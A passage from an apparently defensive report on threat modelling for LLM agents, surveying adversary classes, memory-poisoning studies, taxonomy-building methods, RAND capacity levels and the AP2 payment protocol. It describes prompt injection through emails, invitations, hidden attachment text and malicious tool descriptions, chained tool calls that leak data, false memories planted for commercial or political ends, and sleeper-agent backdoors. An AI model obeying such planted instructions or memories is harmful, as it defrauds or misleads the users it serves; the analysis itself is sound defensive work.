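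A patient adversary can also spread an attack over several permitted actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to email people outside the company. Tallam points out that a separate check on each action will approve both, although together they leak the document. Wang and colleagues tested a published technique that chains harmless-looking tool calls in this way, and it succeeded every time against an undefended agent. Their defence keeps a running record of anything relevant to security and checks it before each action, which cut the success rate to 8.3 per cent.

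Tallam puts thieves who log in with someone else's credentials in the same class as dishonest employees. Thieves look like the user to the agent, but the company has to respond to them differently. Resetting a stolen password can lock out a thief, but it won't stop a dishonest employee, who will be given the new one.

### The author of content the agent reads

This adversary has no login and attacks by writing something that will end up in the agent's context. The usual goals are to trigger an action, such as a payment, or to extract private information. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on assistants through emails and calendar invitations, assumes an attacker who knows the target's email address but has no expertise in machine learning. Whether a stranger's invitation appears in the calendar automatically depends on the user's settings, so some users can prevent this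 by changing one setting.

An author who wants a lasting effect needs more conditions to hold. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied adversaries who try to plant a false statement about the user in an assistant's long-term memory. Such an adversary can't read the memory and won't be present when the assistant uses it. The user has to give the assistant the adversary's document, the assistant has to save the statement, and a later request has to bring it back. The invoice assistant's ordinary work meets all three conditions.

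### The supplier of a tool or plug-in

A malicious tool supplier doesn't have to persuade the model of anything, because its code runs with permissions the agent has already granted. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plug-in that waits for particular prompts before it takes unauthorised actions. A supplier can also attack through text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an MCP server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions and sends sensitive data to its owner. The supplier may want data, money or lasting control of many agents at once. It needs programming skill, a product that people want and, above all, somebody to install it.

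The maker of a harmful tool may be honest. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps and extend with third-party plug-ins. It cites an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26 per cent of the community-contributed tools it covered. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes, but they let an attacker take over a tool. The joinery firm has reason to trust the maker of its accounting software, which wants to keep its customers. That trust does not protect the firm if an attacker has got into the maker's server, and the assistant would not notice any difference.

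### The co-tenant

A co-tenant is someone else the same agent serves, such as another customer of a hosted service or a colleague in the same office. How dangerous a co-tenant is depends on what they share with the other tenants. Deng and colleagues consider tenants who share a machine, where a malicious tenant tries to break out of an isolated workspace to read other tenants' memory or run system commands. This attack requires technical skill and a flaw in the isolation.

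An adversary can be an ordinary user who shares an agent's memory with other users. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who has no special privileges and can send as many requests as the rate limit allows. These requests leave records in the shared memory, and the agent draws on those records when it answers the victim, who is another ordinary user.

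A shared memory is supposed to hold what different people have said, which makes it hard to define when an attack has succeeded. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) treats each person's statements as authoritative only for that person. An attack succeeds when the agent relies on a memory as a preference, decision or permission that nobody entitled to give it expressed. Suppose, in the constructed example, that the joinery firm lets its workshop foreman use the assistant, and the foreman types that the owner has approved a new supplier for payment without confirmation. The assistant can harmlessly remember that the foreman said so, but the attack succeeds if it later pays that supplier as though the owner had given the order.

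### The insider

A malicious user works through the agent and within its rules, while an insider can change those rules. In Dehghantanha's examples, insiders hide a command among the agent's standing instructions for later use, or turn off logging before a theft so that it leaves no record. They may want money, data or revenge. Their job already gives them nearly everything they need, as long as no second person reviews their changes.

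Tallam extends the class to include honest insiders whose authority someone else misuses. This is the confused-deputy attack, which the National Cyber Security Centre's post compared to prompt injection. It gives designers a reason to limit even a trusted administrator's agent.

### The hostile or compromised agent

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. An agent that is compromised, badly configured or acting on manipulated orders may try to use more authority than anyone meant to give it. According to Chu, a single compromised agent can affect a whole network when agents accept messages because of the sender's role. The attack therefore depends on another agent trusting the messages it receives. The goals and motives behind the attack are those of whoever took control of the compromised agent. An agent that misbehaves without anyone directing it is a different kind of threat and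 needs separate treatment.

Tallam's remedy is to limit every agent to the permissions that all the members of its chain of delegation hold. Suppose the invoice assistant can read mail, edit its memory and pay bills, and hands attachments to a document agent that can read mail and search the web. The document agent's authority in this task is the overlap:

{read mail, edit memory, pay} ∩ {read mail, search web} = {read mail}

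An attacker who takes over the document agent can't use it to make a payment, but can have it report a false account number to the assistant, which can pay. The overlap limits only what a compromised agent does itself, so the firm also needs a check on what the assistant accepts from it.

### The person who shares the device or account

*Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) uses the term "intimate adversary" for someone who secretly uses another person's phone. The term covers current and former partners, close friends, relatives and flatmates who share the phone or often have access to it. The study assumes that they have little technical knowledge. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025), which concerns people living with abusive partners, adds that such adversaries monitor a partner through shared devices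 and accounts, and can get into other devices.

An adversary such as a suspicious partner needs only an unlocked device and a few minutes alone with it. An agent lets them learn more in that time, because they can ask it where the owner has been and who the owner has been writing to instead of scrolling through months of messages.

Deleting the record beforehand may not remove all of a user's personal details. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) posed as invented users in about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. All five still revealed some personal details after the researchers had deleted everything they could. The memory that users could inspect also showed, on average, about 20 per cent fewer details than the agents had stored. The researchers warn that people who share an account may be able to retrieve one another's information.

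The agent can't assume that an unfamiliar user is hostile. According to the phone study, friends and relatives often borrow a phone for something harmless, such as watching a video.

### Who is missing from the published lists

Four of these sources list adversaries or untrusted parties for agents in general, or for a widely used kind of agent. The table shows their classes alongside the roles described above.

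| Role | Dehghantanha | Deng and colleagues | Tallam | Chu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | External attacker | Only as malicious tenant | Malicious or compromised user | User |
| Author of content | Malicious content provider | External content attacker | Adversarial content source | Environment |
| Supplier of a tool | Supply-chain attacker, compromised service | Supply-chain attacker | Compromised connector or tool | Supply-chain actor |
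| Co-tenant | None | Malicious tenant | None | Partly, under user |
| Insider | Insider or developer | None | Insider with elevated authority | Developer, operator |
| Hostile or compromised agent | None | None | Malicious agent | Peer agent |
| Person sharing a device or account | None | None | None | None |

Dehghantanha's five classes omit the co-tenant, the hostile agent and the person who shares a device, although the same survey discusses attacks that spread between agents. Tallam's five omit the co-tenant and the person who shares a device, which is a little surprising because Tallam's design assumes an agent that serves several people at once and has to keep them apart. Deng and colleagues' three classes omit the most: insiders, hostile agents, people who share a device, and malicious users who aren't trying to reach another tenant. They chose to concentrate on untrusted outside interactions.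 They also exclude social engineering away from the agent, so a fraudster who follows up a false invoice by phoning the bookkeeper is partly outside their analysis.

Chu's six "actor classes" come closest to a full list. They are parties that a design might wrongly assume are honest, and Chu argues that a defence is unsound if it assumes all six are. One is the operator, the company that runs the agent. The other three lists omit the operator because they are written for the operator to use. Jarin and colleagues do count the platform as an adversary. Its main aim is to give personalised answers, but it may keep personal information that users never meant it to store and use it for other purposes. Whether that makes the company an adversary depends on whether such use goes against the user's interests, and the user and the company might well disagree about that.

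None of the four includes the person who shares a device, an adversary similar to Shostack's children with time limits on their phones. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025) offers an explanation. In threat modelling of systems, engineers are the experts and look for threats that apply generally, whereas in human-centred threat modelling, practitioners ask particular people what they are afraid of and treat them as the experts on their own risks. For example, an engineer who draws the trust boundaries of a home assistant sees a correct passcode and an authorised session, but the owner may fear that the person using it is a former husband who has a key to the house.

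### A grid instead of a list

Chu also describes adversaries by four attributes. Their position is external (no access, but able to plant content), semi-trusted (legitimate but limited access) or supply-chain (able to compromise models, tools or software frameworks). Their knowledge is black-box if they see only inputs and outputs, gray-box if they also know how the system is built, and white-box if they have full access, including to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Their goal is to breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. Their persistence is either a single interaction or a long campaign. Together, these attributes give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations.

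Chu places two attacks in the grid. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses a model's weights to compute a string of characters that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The last column adds the timber fraud from the constructed example, with a stranger as the sender.

| Attribute | GCG | Sleeper agent | Timber fraud |
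|---|---|---|---|
| Position | External | Supply-chain | External |
| Knowledge | White-box | White-box, through training | Black-box |
| Goal | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Persistence | One-shot | Persistent | Unclear |

The grid shows that GCG and the timber fraud differ in what the adversary must know. GCG requires a model's weights, which many companies keep secret, and Li and colleagues consider attacks of this kind impractical against most agents. The fraud requires only an email account, so a firm that is short of time should address it first.

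Some placements are debatable. If the agent's own user types the GCG string, "semi-trusted" describes the position better than "external". The timber fraud is hard to place on persistence because the stranger sends one email but the false account number diverts two payments, three weeks apart. Chu separately classifies attacks by the time between planting them and the harm they do. In that classification, the later payment belongs to the class of attacks that cross from one session to another.

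People who know the organisation well are harder to place in the grid. It has no position for a developer or administrator with full access, although Chu's list of actors includes developers and operators. Denise is external, but her knowledge doesn't match any of the three levels because she knows a great deal about the firm and nothing about the model. Papers also use the labels differently. Wang and colleagues' "grey-box" adversary watches everything the agent does, including the user's instructions, which gives much more intimate knowledge than an architecture diagram.

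### Motives other than theft

The grid's goals are also coarse. It classes both of Chu's attacks and the timber fraud as breaches of integrity, which means only that the agent does something it shouldn't. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, uses four goals: corrupting the agent's output, leaking private information, secretly reporting on the user, and making the agent exceed its intended scope. Dehghantanha has seven and usefully separates outcomes, such as fraud and stolen data, from "enablers", such as a lasting foothold, which help adversaries get something else. Even so, a company that wanted an assistant to recommend its timber would fall under the general heading of corrupted output.

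Pulipaka and colleagues give such companies a category of their own. They divided the false memories that an adversary might plant into seven categories, three that affect what an assistant says and four that affect what it does. They tried to plant 700 false memories in six models from the spring of 2026. The last column below averages the published results over the six models.

| Category | Example of a false memory | Goals tested | Attempts that stored it |
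|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial manipulation | The user prefers one brand of cola, or thinks a restaurant chain is unsafe | 211 | 32% |
| Political or ideological influence | The user supports a flat tax, or distrusts official inflation figures | 196 | 31% |
| Invented personal details | The user has diabetes, or large debts | 93 | 27% |
| Sabotage | The user wants a security alarm to tolerate ten times as many failed logins | 50 | 24% |
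| Hijacking of systems and resources | The user wants one office to have unlimited use of a service | 60 | 23% |
| Spreading to other people | The user wants a certain link in every company announcement | 45 | 20% |
| Theft of data | The user wants all backups sent to an outside address | 45 | 18% |

The percentages combine three versions of the attack with five defence settings, so they don't show how vulnerable an unprotected assistant is. With the strongest attack and no added defence, the assistants' own memory tools stored 64 to 99.8 per cent of the false memories about what the user likes, believes or is, and 6.5 to 97 per cent of those meant to change an agent's actions, depending on the model.

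Data theft, which many designers would think of first, was the hardest goal to plant in an agent's memory, while commercial promotion and political influence were the easiest. That may be because a memory exists to record preferences, so a false preference looks like an ordinary entry, while an instruction to send backups to a stranger resembles requests that models have learned to refuse. The difference between commercial and political goals was too small to mean much, and it was reversed for two of the six models.

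A planted preference mostly stays hidden until it is relevant. When the user later asked about a related subject, a separate program that selects memories retrieved the preference at least 90 per cent of the time. Once in the assistant's context, it affected between 42 and 85 per cent of those conversations. It affected at most 6 per cent of conversations about other subjects. A user who checks the assistant with a few general questions would probably notice nothing.

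These figures measure how models respond to each goal, not how many people pursue it. The researchers chose the categories themselves and had language models write the individual goals. The category of invented personal details partly covers adversaries with no clear commercial or political interest, such as someone who wants to make a rival company's assistant look foolish. It would also cover a former partner with a grudge.

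The joinery firm should add the commercial category to its plans. A timber merchant's website could cause the assistant to store a memory that the firm prefers to buy from that merchant. The assistant would then recommend the merchant whenever the bookkeeper asked where to order oak, and the firm would pay genuine bills for genuine timber at 8 per cent above the going rate. Locking the account numbers and capping daily payments would not prevent this, because the firm would have agreed to every payment. The bookkeeper would need to see that the preference came from the merchant's own website.

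## How a taxonomy of adversaries is built

Denise, the hypothetical former bookkeeper, does not fit well in Chu's grid. Anyone who builds a taxonomy of adversaries has to decide which differences between them matter, and its users will tend to overlook the rest. Builders have often decided by intuition. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) reviewed 73 papers that proposed a taxonomy or typology and found that more than 40 per cent of them gave no method.

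Nickerson and colleagues, who work in information systems, devised a method to replace intuition in building taxonomies. None of its steps is specific to their field. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, found that 77 per cent of 160 articles that built a taxonomy had used the method, but this overstates its popularity because they found most of the articles by looking for works that cite it. Their keyword search of leading journals found 15 articles that built a taxonomy, and only four of them used the method.

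### Nickerson's method

The things to classify are "objects", which here means adversaries. A "dimension" is a respect in which they differ, and its possible values are "characteristics". Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy *T* as a set of *n* dimensions *D*, each with at least two characteristics *C*:

*T* = {*D*ᵢ, *i* = 1, …, *n* | *D*ᵢ = {*C*ᵢⱼ, *j* = 1, …, *k*ᵢ; *k*ᵢ ≥ 2}}

Every object in a taxonomy must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. A dimension called "access" with the characteristics "internal" and "external" therefore works only if no adversary is both, and a former employee whose password still works could be classed as both.

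The builder begins by choosing a meta-characteristic, a general property from which all the dimensions must follow. The choice depends on who will use the taxonomy and why. Nickerson and colleagues give the example of classifying computers. The dimensions would include processor power and memory if the taxonomy is for buyers who want speed, but the interface and the number of programs the machine can run at once if it is for buyers who care about how they will use it.

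Next the builder sets the ending conditions and then works in rounds. A round can start from cases, where the builder collects some objects, notes the characteristics they share and groups these into dimensions. It can also start from theory, where the builder thinks up dimensions and their characteristics, then looks for objects that have each characteristic. Starting from cases is better for a builder with plenty of data but little understanding of the field, and starting from theory is better for one with little data but a good understanding. After each round the builder checks the ending conditions and, if any is not met, begins another round of either kind.

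Nickerson and colleagues tried this on mobile phone applications, with the user's interaction with the application as the meta-characteristic. From voice calls, messaging and mobile television they derived two dimensions, whether the interaction happens in real time and which way information flows. They added a dimension for financial transactions after looking at five more applications, including navigation and advertising. In the third round they started from theory and added the distinction between public and private applications. By the fifth round they had seven dimensions. In the sixth they looked at three more applications, all of which fitted, and stopped.

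They propose eight objective ending conditions.

| Objective condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The builder has examined all the objects or a representative sample | Unseen cases |
| The last round merged or split no objects | Instability |
| The last round added no dimensions or characteristics | Instability |
| The last round merged or split no dimensions or characteristics | Instability |
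| Every characteristic has at least one object | Empty classes |
| No dimension repeats another | Duplication |
| No characteristic appears twice in a dimension | Duplication |
| No combination of characteristics appears twice | Duplication |

The five subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. A concise taxonomy has few enough dimensions to keep in mind, perhaps five to nine, and a robust one has enough to tell the objects apart, so these two conditions can conflict. "Comprehensive" can mean either that the taxonomy can classify every known object or that it includes every dimension that matters. An extendible taxonomy has room for new dimensions, and an explanatory one helps people understand the objects without describing every detail.

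According to Nickerson and colleagues, a taxonomy must meet all five conditions to be useful, but meeting them may not be enough. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

### Vague adversaries in safety policies

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, applies the method to people who might misuse frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and concentrates on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers can't recall these models after release, so they have to think about adversaries beforehand.

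Many developers publish a safety policy that says how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Zhang collected every description of an adversary from the policies of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no adversaries. Anthropic described adversaries who might want weapons but none who might carry out cyberattacks. Meta wrote of "high-skilled actors" without saying what skills they had. Microsoft was more specific, describing experts with a PhD-level education in a related field. Magic gave one of the fullest descriptions, of a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million worth of computing.

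Vague descriptions of adversaries make test results hard to compare. One developer might test a model with second-year students for a week and another with trained virologists for three months, and both might report that it gives "low-skilled actors" little help. Zhang compares this with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records, where six agencies' scores correlate at between 0.38 and 0.71. A 2022 study attributed 38 per cent of the divergence to the agencies choosing different attributes to rate.

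Zhang wants developers to describe their adversaries in a common vocabulary before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Developers could still disagree about which adversaries to worry about, but readers would see where they disagree. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have the most reason to do this, but Zhang found they had published very little about their adversaries.

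### Six attributes and 29 tiers

Zhang's meta-characteristic is the set of capacities that would help an adversary use AI systems to do harm. Zhang drew the attributes, his term for dimensions, from four earlier works. Two are reports by RAND, an American research organisation, the first on protecting model weights from theft and the later one on AI agents' biological capabilities. The others are an analysis of how to deter the use of weapons of mass destruction and the Cyber Kill Chain, Lockheed Martin's division of a cyberattack into seven stages. Zhang turned the concerns that recurred in these works into six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

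| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None | Knows the concepts, follows protocols | Has some expertise, can plan | Carries out the work and fixes problems alone | Has intuitive mastery |
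| Organisational capacity (C) | One person or a tiny cluster | A few people with an informal leader | Defined roles | Central command | An institution that retains knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, lasting facilities | (no tier) |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
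| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

This makes 5 × 5 + 4 = 29 tiers. A profile takes one tier from each row, so the grid can express 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 profiles. This count assumes that tiers of different attributes can be combined freely, as Zhang says they can. Some combinations make little sense, such as an institution of more than a hundred people with less than $1,000 and under a day to act, so the grid allows many more profiles than there are kinds of adversary.

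A few tiers overlap. Magic's adversary, with exactly $1 million, belongs to both the third and fourth financial tiers. The organisational tiers also have rough headcounts that share endpoints, so a group of twelve could fit two tiers. These overlaps are easy to correct, but a group of eight people under strict central command is harder to place, because it has the headcount of the second tier and the structure of the fourth.

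### Where the money and time tiers come from

Zhang based four of the attributes mainly on existing theories. The organisational tiers, for instance, adapt a model of terrorist groups that its author had applied to 254 cases. For the money and time attributes, Zhang looked for data on what attackers had done.

| Financial tier | Example | Approximate cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms, 2010 | $75 at most |
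| $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempt to blow up an airliner with a bomb hidden in underwear, 2009 | Within this range |
| $50,000 to $1 million | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $900,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns by the ransomware group Conti | $6 million a year |
| Over $10 million | Sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo | $69 million |

The main source for the lower tiers is a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Data on expensive operations are scarce, and Zhang calls the top tier preliminary.

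These figures show what attackers spent, but Zhang defines financial capacity as the money available to them. A man who buys a knife for $75 may have $20,000 in the bank. The examples also differ in scope, since Conti's figure covers a year of salaries, tools and services, while the September 11 figure covers a single operation. Zhang describes the boundaries as natural clusters in the data. They may be sensible, but three of the four ($1,000, $1 million and $10 million) are also budget limits in RAND's older scale, so the data alone did not produce them.

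The time tiers are based on two sources. The first, a database of American terrorism cases, has usable dates for 272 of its 1,360 cases. A quarter of those plots took 20 days or less, half took 95 or less, and three quarters took 285 or less. These figures give an interquartile range of 20 to 285 days, although Zhang reports it as 20 to 95. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a system before being detected. In the security company Mandiant's figures for 2025, 42 per cent of intrusions lasted up to a week, 20 per cent eight to 30 days, 27 per cent 31 days to six months, and about 12 per cent longer.

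The tier boundaries at a week, a month and six months match Mandiant's intervals, but none matches the terrorism quartiles. Zhang added the boundary at one day because AI may speed up attacks. Dwell time depends partly on how quickly defenders detect the intruder, so a patient spy caught on the third day counts as a short intrusion. It also leaves out the preparation before the break-in, which is the only part the terrorism data cover. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both sources as rough proxies. A developer who chooses the "one to six months" tier should say which part of the attack those months include.

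### Two profiles that don't match their tiers

Zhang writes a profile as a vector, a list with one tier for each attribute. One example is a group of five criminals who want money:

(S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2)

According to this vector, the criminals can build tools around AI models, know the basic concepts of cyberattacks, have an informal leader, own purpose-built infrastructure, can spend between $50,000 and $1 million, and will work on the attack for a week at most. In Zhang's prose, however, they have "intermediate" technical fluency, which is Zhang's name for tier S2. They also rent their infrastructure, while I3 is for people who own and control theirs. Rented equipment would fit I2, or even I1, which includes computing power that anyone can buy. The description therefore supports (S2, P2, C2, I2, F3, T2) at most.

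The other example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and has spent several months on the plan. Zhang's vector for this profile is (S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4). However, the researcher has little experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which nearly matches the definition of S1. The technical tier is one too high in both profiles.

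Zhang recommends matching the effort that testers put into drawing out dangerous abilities to the adversary's technical tier. Testers playing an S1 adversary would type prompts into an ordinary interface, while those playing an S2 adversary would run their own copy of the model. The difference is large for an open-weight model, because people who run their own copy can avoid the filters that a hosted service adds. A test at S2 could therefore exaggerate the help that an S1 adversary would get.

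Other users of the taxonomy could make similar mistakes. Zhang reports no trial in which several people assigned tiers to the same description, so the project doesn't show how often they would agree. Still, readers can find these errors because the tiers have definitions. They could not have checked the assignments if Zhang had simply called both adversaries "moderately capable".

### RAND's single scale

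RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, ranks attacks on a single five-level scale of "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues use the same scale in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) to plan how to protect AI companies' research secrets.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
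| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC3, insiders | Often one, with less expertise | Not specified | Much less | Significant access to the organisation |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's legal cover |
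| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

RAND recognised that attackers differ in several ways at once, but deliberately simplified these differences into levels, each of which includes the capacities of all the levels below it. A company can therefore aim for "security level 3", meaning protection against operations up to OC3, and everyone involved will know roughly what that requires. The levels have titles such as "amateur attempts", but RAND treats these as examples and uses the full definitions to determine what belongs at each level.

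Zhang's profiles have no such order. One profile clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. As Zhang scores them, the criminals are ahead of the researcher on technical sophistication, organisation, infrastructure and money, and the researcher is ahead on domain knowledge and time. A developer who wanted a single standard that covered both would have to take the higher tier in each row:

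(S3, P3, C2, I3, F3, T4)

That describes an adversary stronger than either of them, and preparing for it may cost more than preparing for the two separately.

Insiders are the hardest attackers to place on RAND's scale. A disgruntled researcher may have little money or hacking skill, but RAND puts such people at OC3 alongside world-renowned criminal groups. RAND's reason, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, is that a company has to invest about as much to defend against either, although the measures partly differ. OC3 is therefore a level of defensive effort as much as a kind of attacker. Denise would also be hard to place. Her budget and skills suggest OC1, and her grudge and knowledge of the firm resemble those of the insiders at OC3, but she no longer has their access.

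### Archetypes or a grid

An archetype is in effect a named combination of attribute values. The eight original attributes in Intel's library allow 38,400 combinations if each attribute takes one value, and the library includes about twenty of them. According to Casey's 2016 message to OASIS, Intel's team settled the attributes first and derived the archetypes from them.

Names are quick to use in a meeting, group attributes that tend to occur together, and usually convey a motive. But a list of names includes only the adversaries its builders thought of. A grid makes it harder to leave something out by accident, because an empty field is visible. It can also describe uneven profiles, such as Zhang's example of a few home-grown extremists with little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and patience.

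But a developer can't tell from the grid which profiles deserve attention. Testing all 12,500 at one a day would take 34 years, so somebody has to choose, and will probably choose the adversaries who come to mind first. Zhang chose two, named them, and included a motive in each description, although the vector has no component for motive.

A more practical approach is to use the grid to question a short list of archetypes, changing one attribute of each at a time. In Zhang's grid that gives 5 × 4 + 3 = 23 variations per archetype, few enough for a team to discuss in an afternoon. Most will be uninteresting or impossible. For the graduate researcher, a useful variation might be the same person with $200,000 from a sympathiser. The researcher could then pay for equipment that the university would never let a student use alone.

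### Who checks the ending conditions

Zhang reports that the taxonomy meets all thirteen ending conditions. Zhang judged each condition, relying largely on the same literature that had supplied the attributes.

The first condition requires a representative sample of objects. Zhang says the attributes came from a "full review" of the literature, although the same chapter also calls the review "targeted". Zhang examined writings about adversaries, which cover the people their authors already worried about. Nobody has a list of all the people who might misuse a model, so nobody can show that a sample of them is representative. The condition that every tier has at least one object is also less strict than it sounds, because Zhang counts any plausible adversary as an object, real or not.

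The three stability conditions depend on what happens in the last round. Suppose that a share *q* of the adversaries nobody has examined would need a new class, and that the builder looks at *m* of them, chosen at random. The chance that all of them fit, so that the builder stops, is

(1 − *q*)ᵐ

If one in five new cases would need a new class and the builder looks at three, the chance that none of the three needs one is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Bringing that below 5 per cent would take 14 cases. Nickerson and colleagues looked at three applications in their last round, and did not choose them at random. In the last round that Zhang describes, *m* was apparently zero. The existing attributes and tiers were reviewed again without any new cases, so the round could not have turned up a case that did not fit them.

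Zhang's taxonomy is almost certain to be comprehensive in the sense of classifying every adversary, because everybody has some amount of money and time, and the top and bottom tiers are open-ended. It is harder to tell whether six attributes are enough, since placing more people on the same six scales can't answer that. The ending conditions show that the taxonomy is fairly tidy and that Zhang had stopped changing it, but not that it is complete.

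Kundisch and colleagues extended the method in ways that address part of this. They advise builders to do at least one round from theory and one from cases. Zhang used cases to set the money and time tiers, but took the attributes themselves from the literature. Kundisch and colleagues also add a separate evaluation after the builder has met the ending conditions, with goals that the builder sets at the start. Only 34 per cent of the 164 articles in their full sample evaluated a taxonomy, usually by showing how some real objects fitted into it. A stronger check would use incidents or other analysts' findings that were not used to build the taxonomy.

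### Adding what an agent's adversary needs

Zhang's adversaries use an AI model to harm other people. The adversaries of an agent work against the agent's own owner or user, and capacity alone says little about how they would do it. In the constructed example, suppose that Denise and a stranger each spend a fortnight on the timber fraud. Both use a public chatbot, a laptop and an email account, and both know the basics of invoice fraud. Both get the same vector:

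(S1, P2, C1, I1, F1, T3)

Yet Denise knows the payment rule and will persist after the fraud stops being profitable, while the stranger will look for another target. To distinguish them, the firm needs at least four more attributes: the adversary's channel to the agent, knowledge of this firm, goal, and motivation. Zhang's taxonomy leaves out the last two because its meta-characteristic covers only capacities.

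The firm could instead apply Nickerson's method from the beginning, with a different meta-characteristic, namely whatever affects whether someone can and would make the assistant act against the firm. The first round might start from Denise, the stranger, and the foreman who falsely tells the assistant that the owner has approved a supplier. They differ in channel and in whether they know the payment rule. A second round, from theory, would add goal and main motivation. It would record only the main motivation because Denise wants both revenge and money, and the method allows each adversary only one value per dimension. A third round might consider a criminal who breaks into the payment server and the bookkeeper's suspicious partner, who reads the assistant's messages at home. In the last round, the firm would add a competitor who wants its customer list.

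| Constructed adversary | Channel | Knows the payment rule | Goal | Main motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Email | No | Payment | Gain |
| Denise | Email | Yes | Payment | Grudge |
| Foreman | Chat window | Yes | Payment | Gain |
| Criminal in the payment server | Tool server | No | Payment | Gain |
| Suspicious partner | Chat window | No | Information | Control |
| Competitor | Email | No | Information | Gain |

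These attributes give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. Adding all of Zhang's attributes would give 450,000, most of them useless to a twelve-person firm. Nickerson and colleagues advise builders to drop any characteristic that has the same value for nearly every object, and nearly everyone in the table is at the bottom of Zhang's scales for money and organisation. The criminal in the payment server is the most likely exception, so the firm might keep technical skill and leave out the rest.

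The competitor fits the taxonomy without any changes, every value has at least one adversary, and nothing repeats. Even so, the taxonomy has no place for a timber merchant whose website gets the assistant to remember a false preference for that merchant's oak. The merchant's channel is a web page, and the goal is to win genuine orders at a higher price. The firm would miss this gap if it took six adversaries as a fair sample and declared the taxonomy finished. It could find the missing channel by listing everything the assistant reads, without having to imagine the merchant.

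## From adversaries to a ranked list of threats in a design

The joinery firm's taxonomy had no category for the timber merchant's website because the firm started with people and didn't list everything its assistant reads. An analyst who lists both the adversaries and what the assistant reads can ask which adversary could do harm at which point. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's rules for LLM agents that shop and pay on people's behalf, and catalogues 48 threats, each with a score. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time, so the researchers worked from the specification and built their own test system.

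### How a payment works under AP2

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the user authorised the payment. The protocol has five roles:

- the shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and prepares the mandates;
- the merchant, which may use an LLM agent of its own, signs the final checkout;
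- the credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for that purchase;
- the merchant's payment processor settles the payment and returns a receipt;
- the trusted surface, which contains no LLM, shows the user what the mandates say and obtains consent.

When the user is present, they approve the final cart. Both mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout, a short string that changes if any detail of the checkout changes, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, also lets the agent buy while the user is away. The user first approves "open" mandates that set limits such as a maximum price. The shopping agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a particular cart, and the merchant and credential provider check that the cart is within the limits.

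These signatures protect a transaction only from the moment of signing, so they don't cover what the shopping agent read beforehand, such as catalogue entries, tool results and messages from other agents. The invoice assistant in the constructed example would have the same gap if it signed its payment orders. A signature would prove that the assistant had sent the order for £4,800, but not show that the account number came from white text in an attachment.

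Aviv and colleagues explicitly assume that the cryptography is sound, that implementers follow AP2's rules for signatures and message formats, and that the trusted surface has no LLM in it. They also leave out the card networks and banks behind the payment processor. An adversary in their model can steal a signing key, but can't forge a signature without one.

### Four actors and what they can already do

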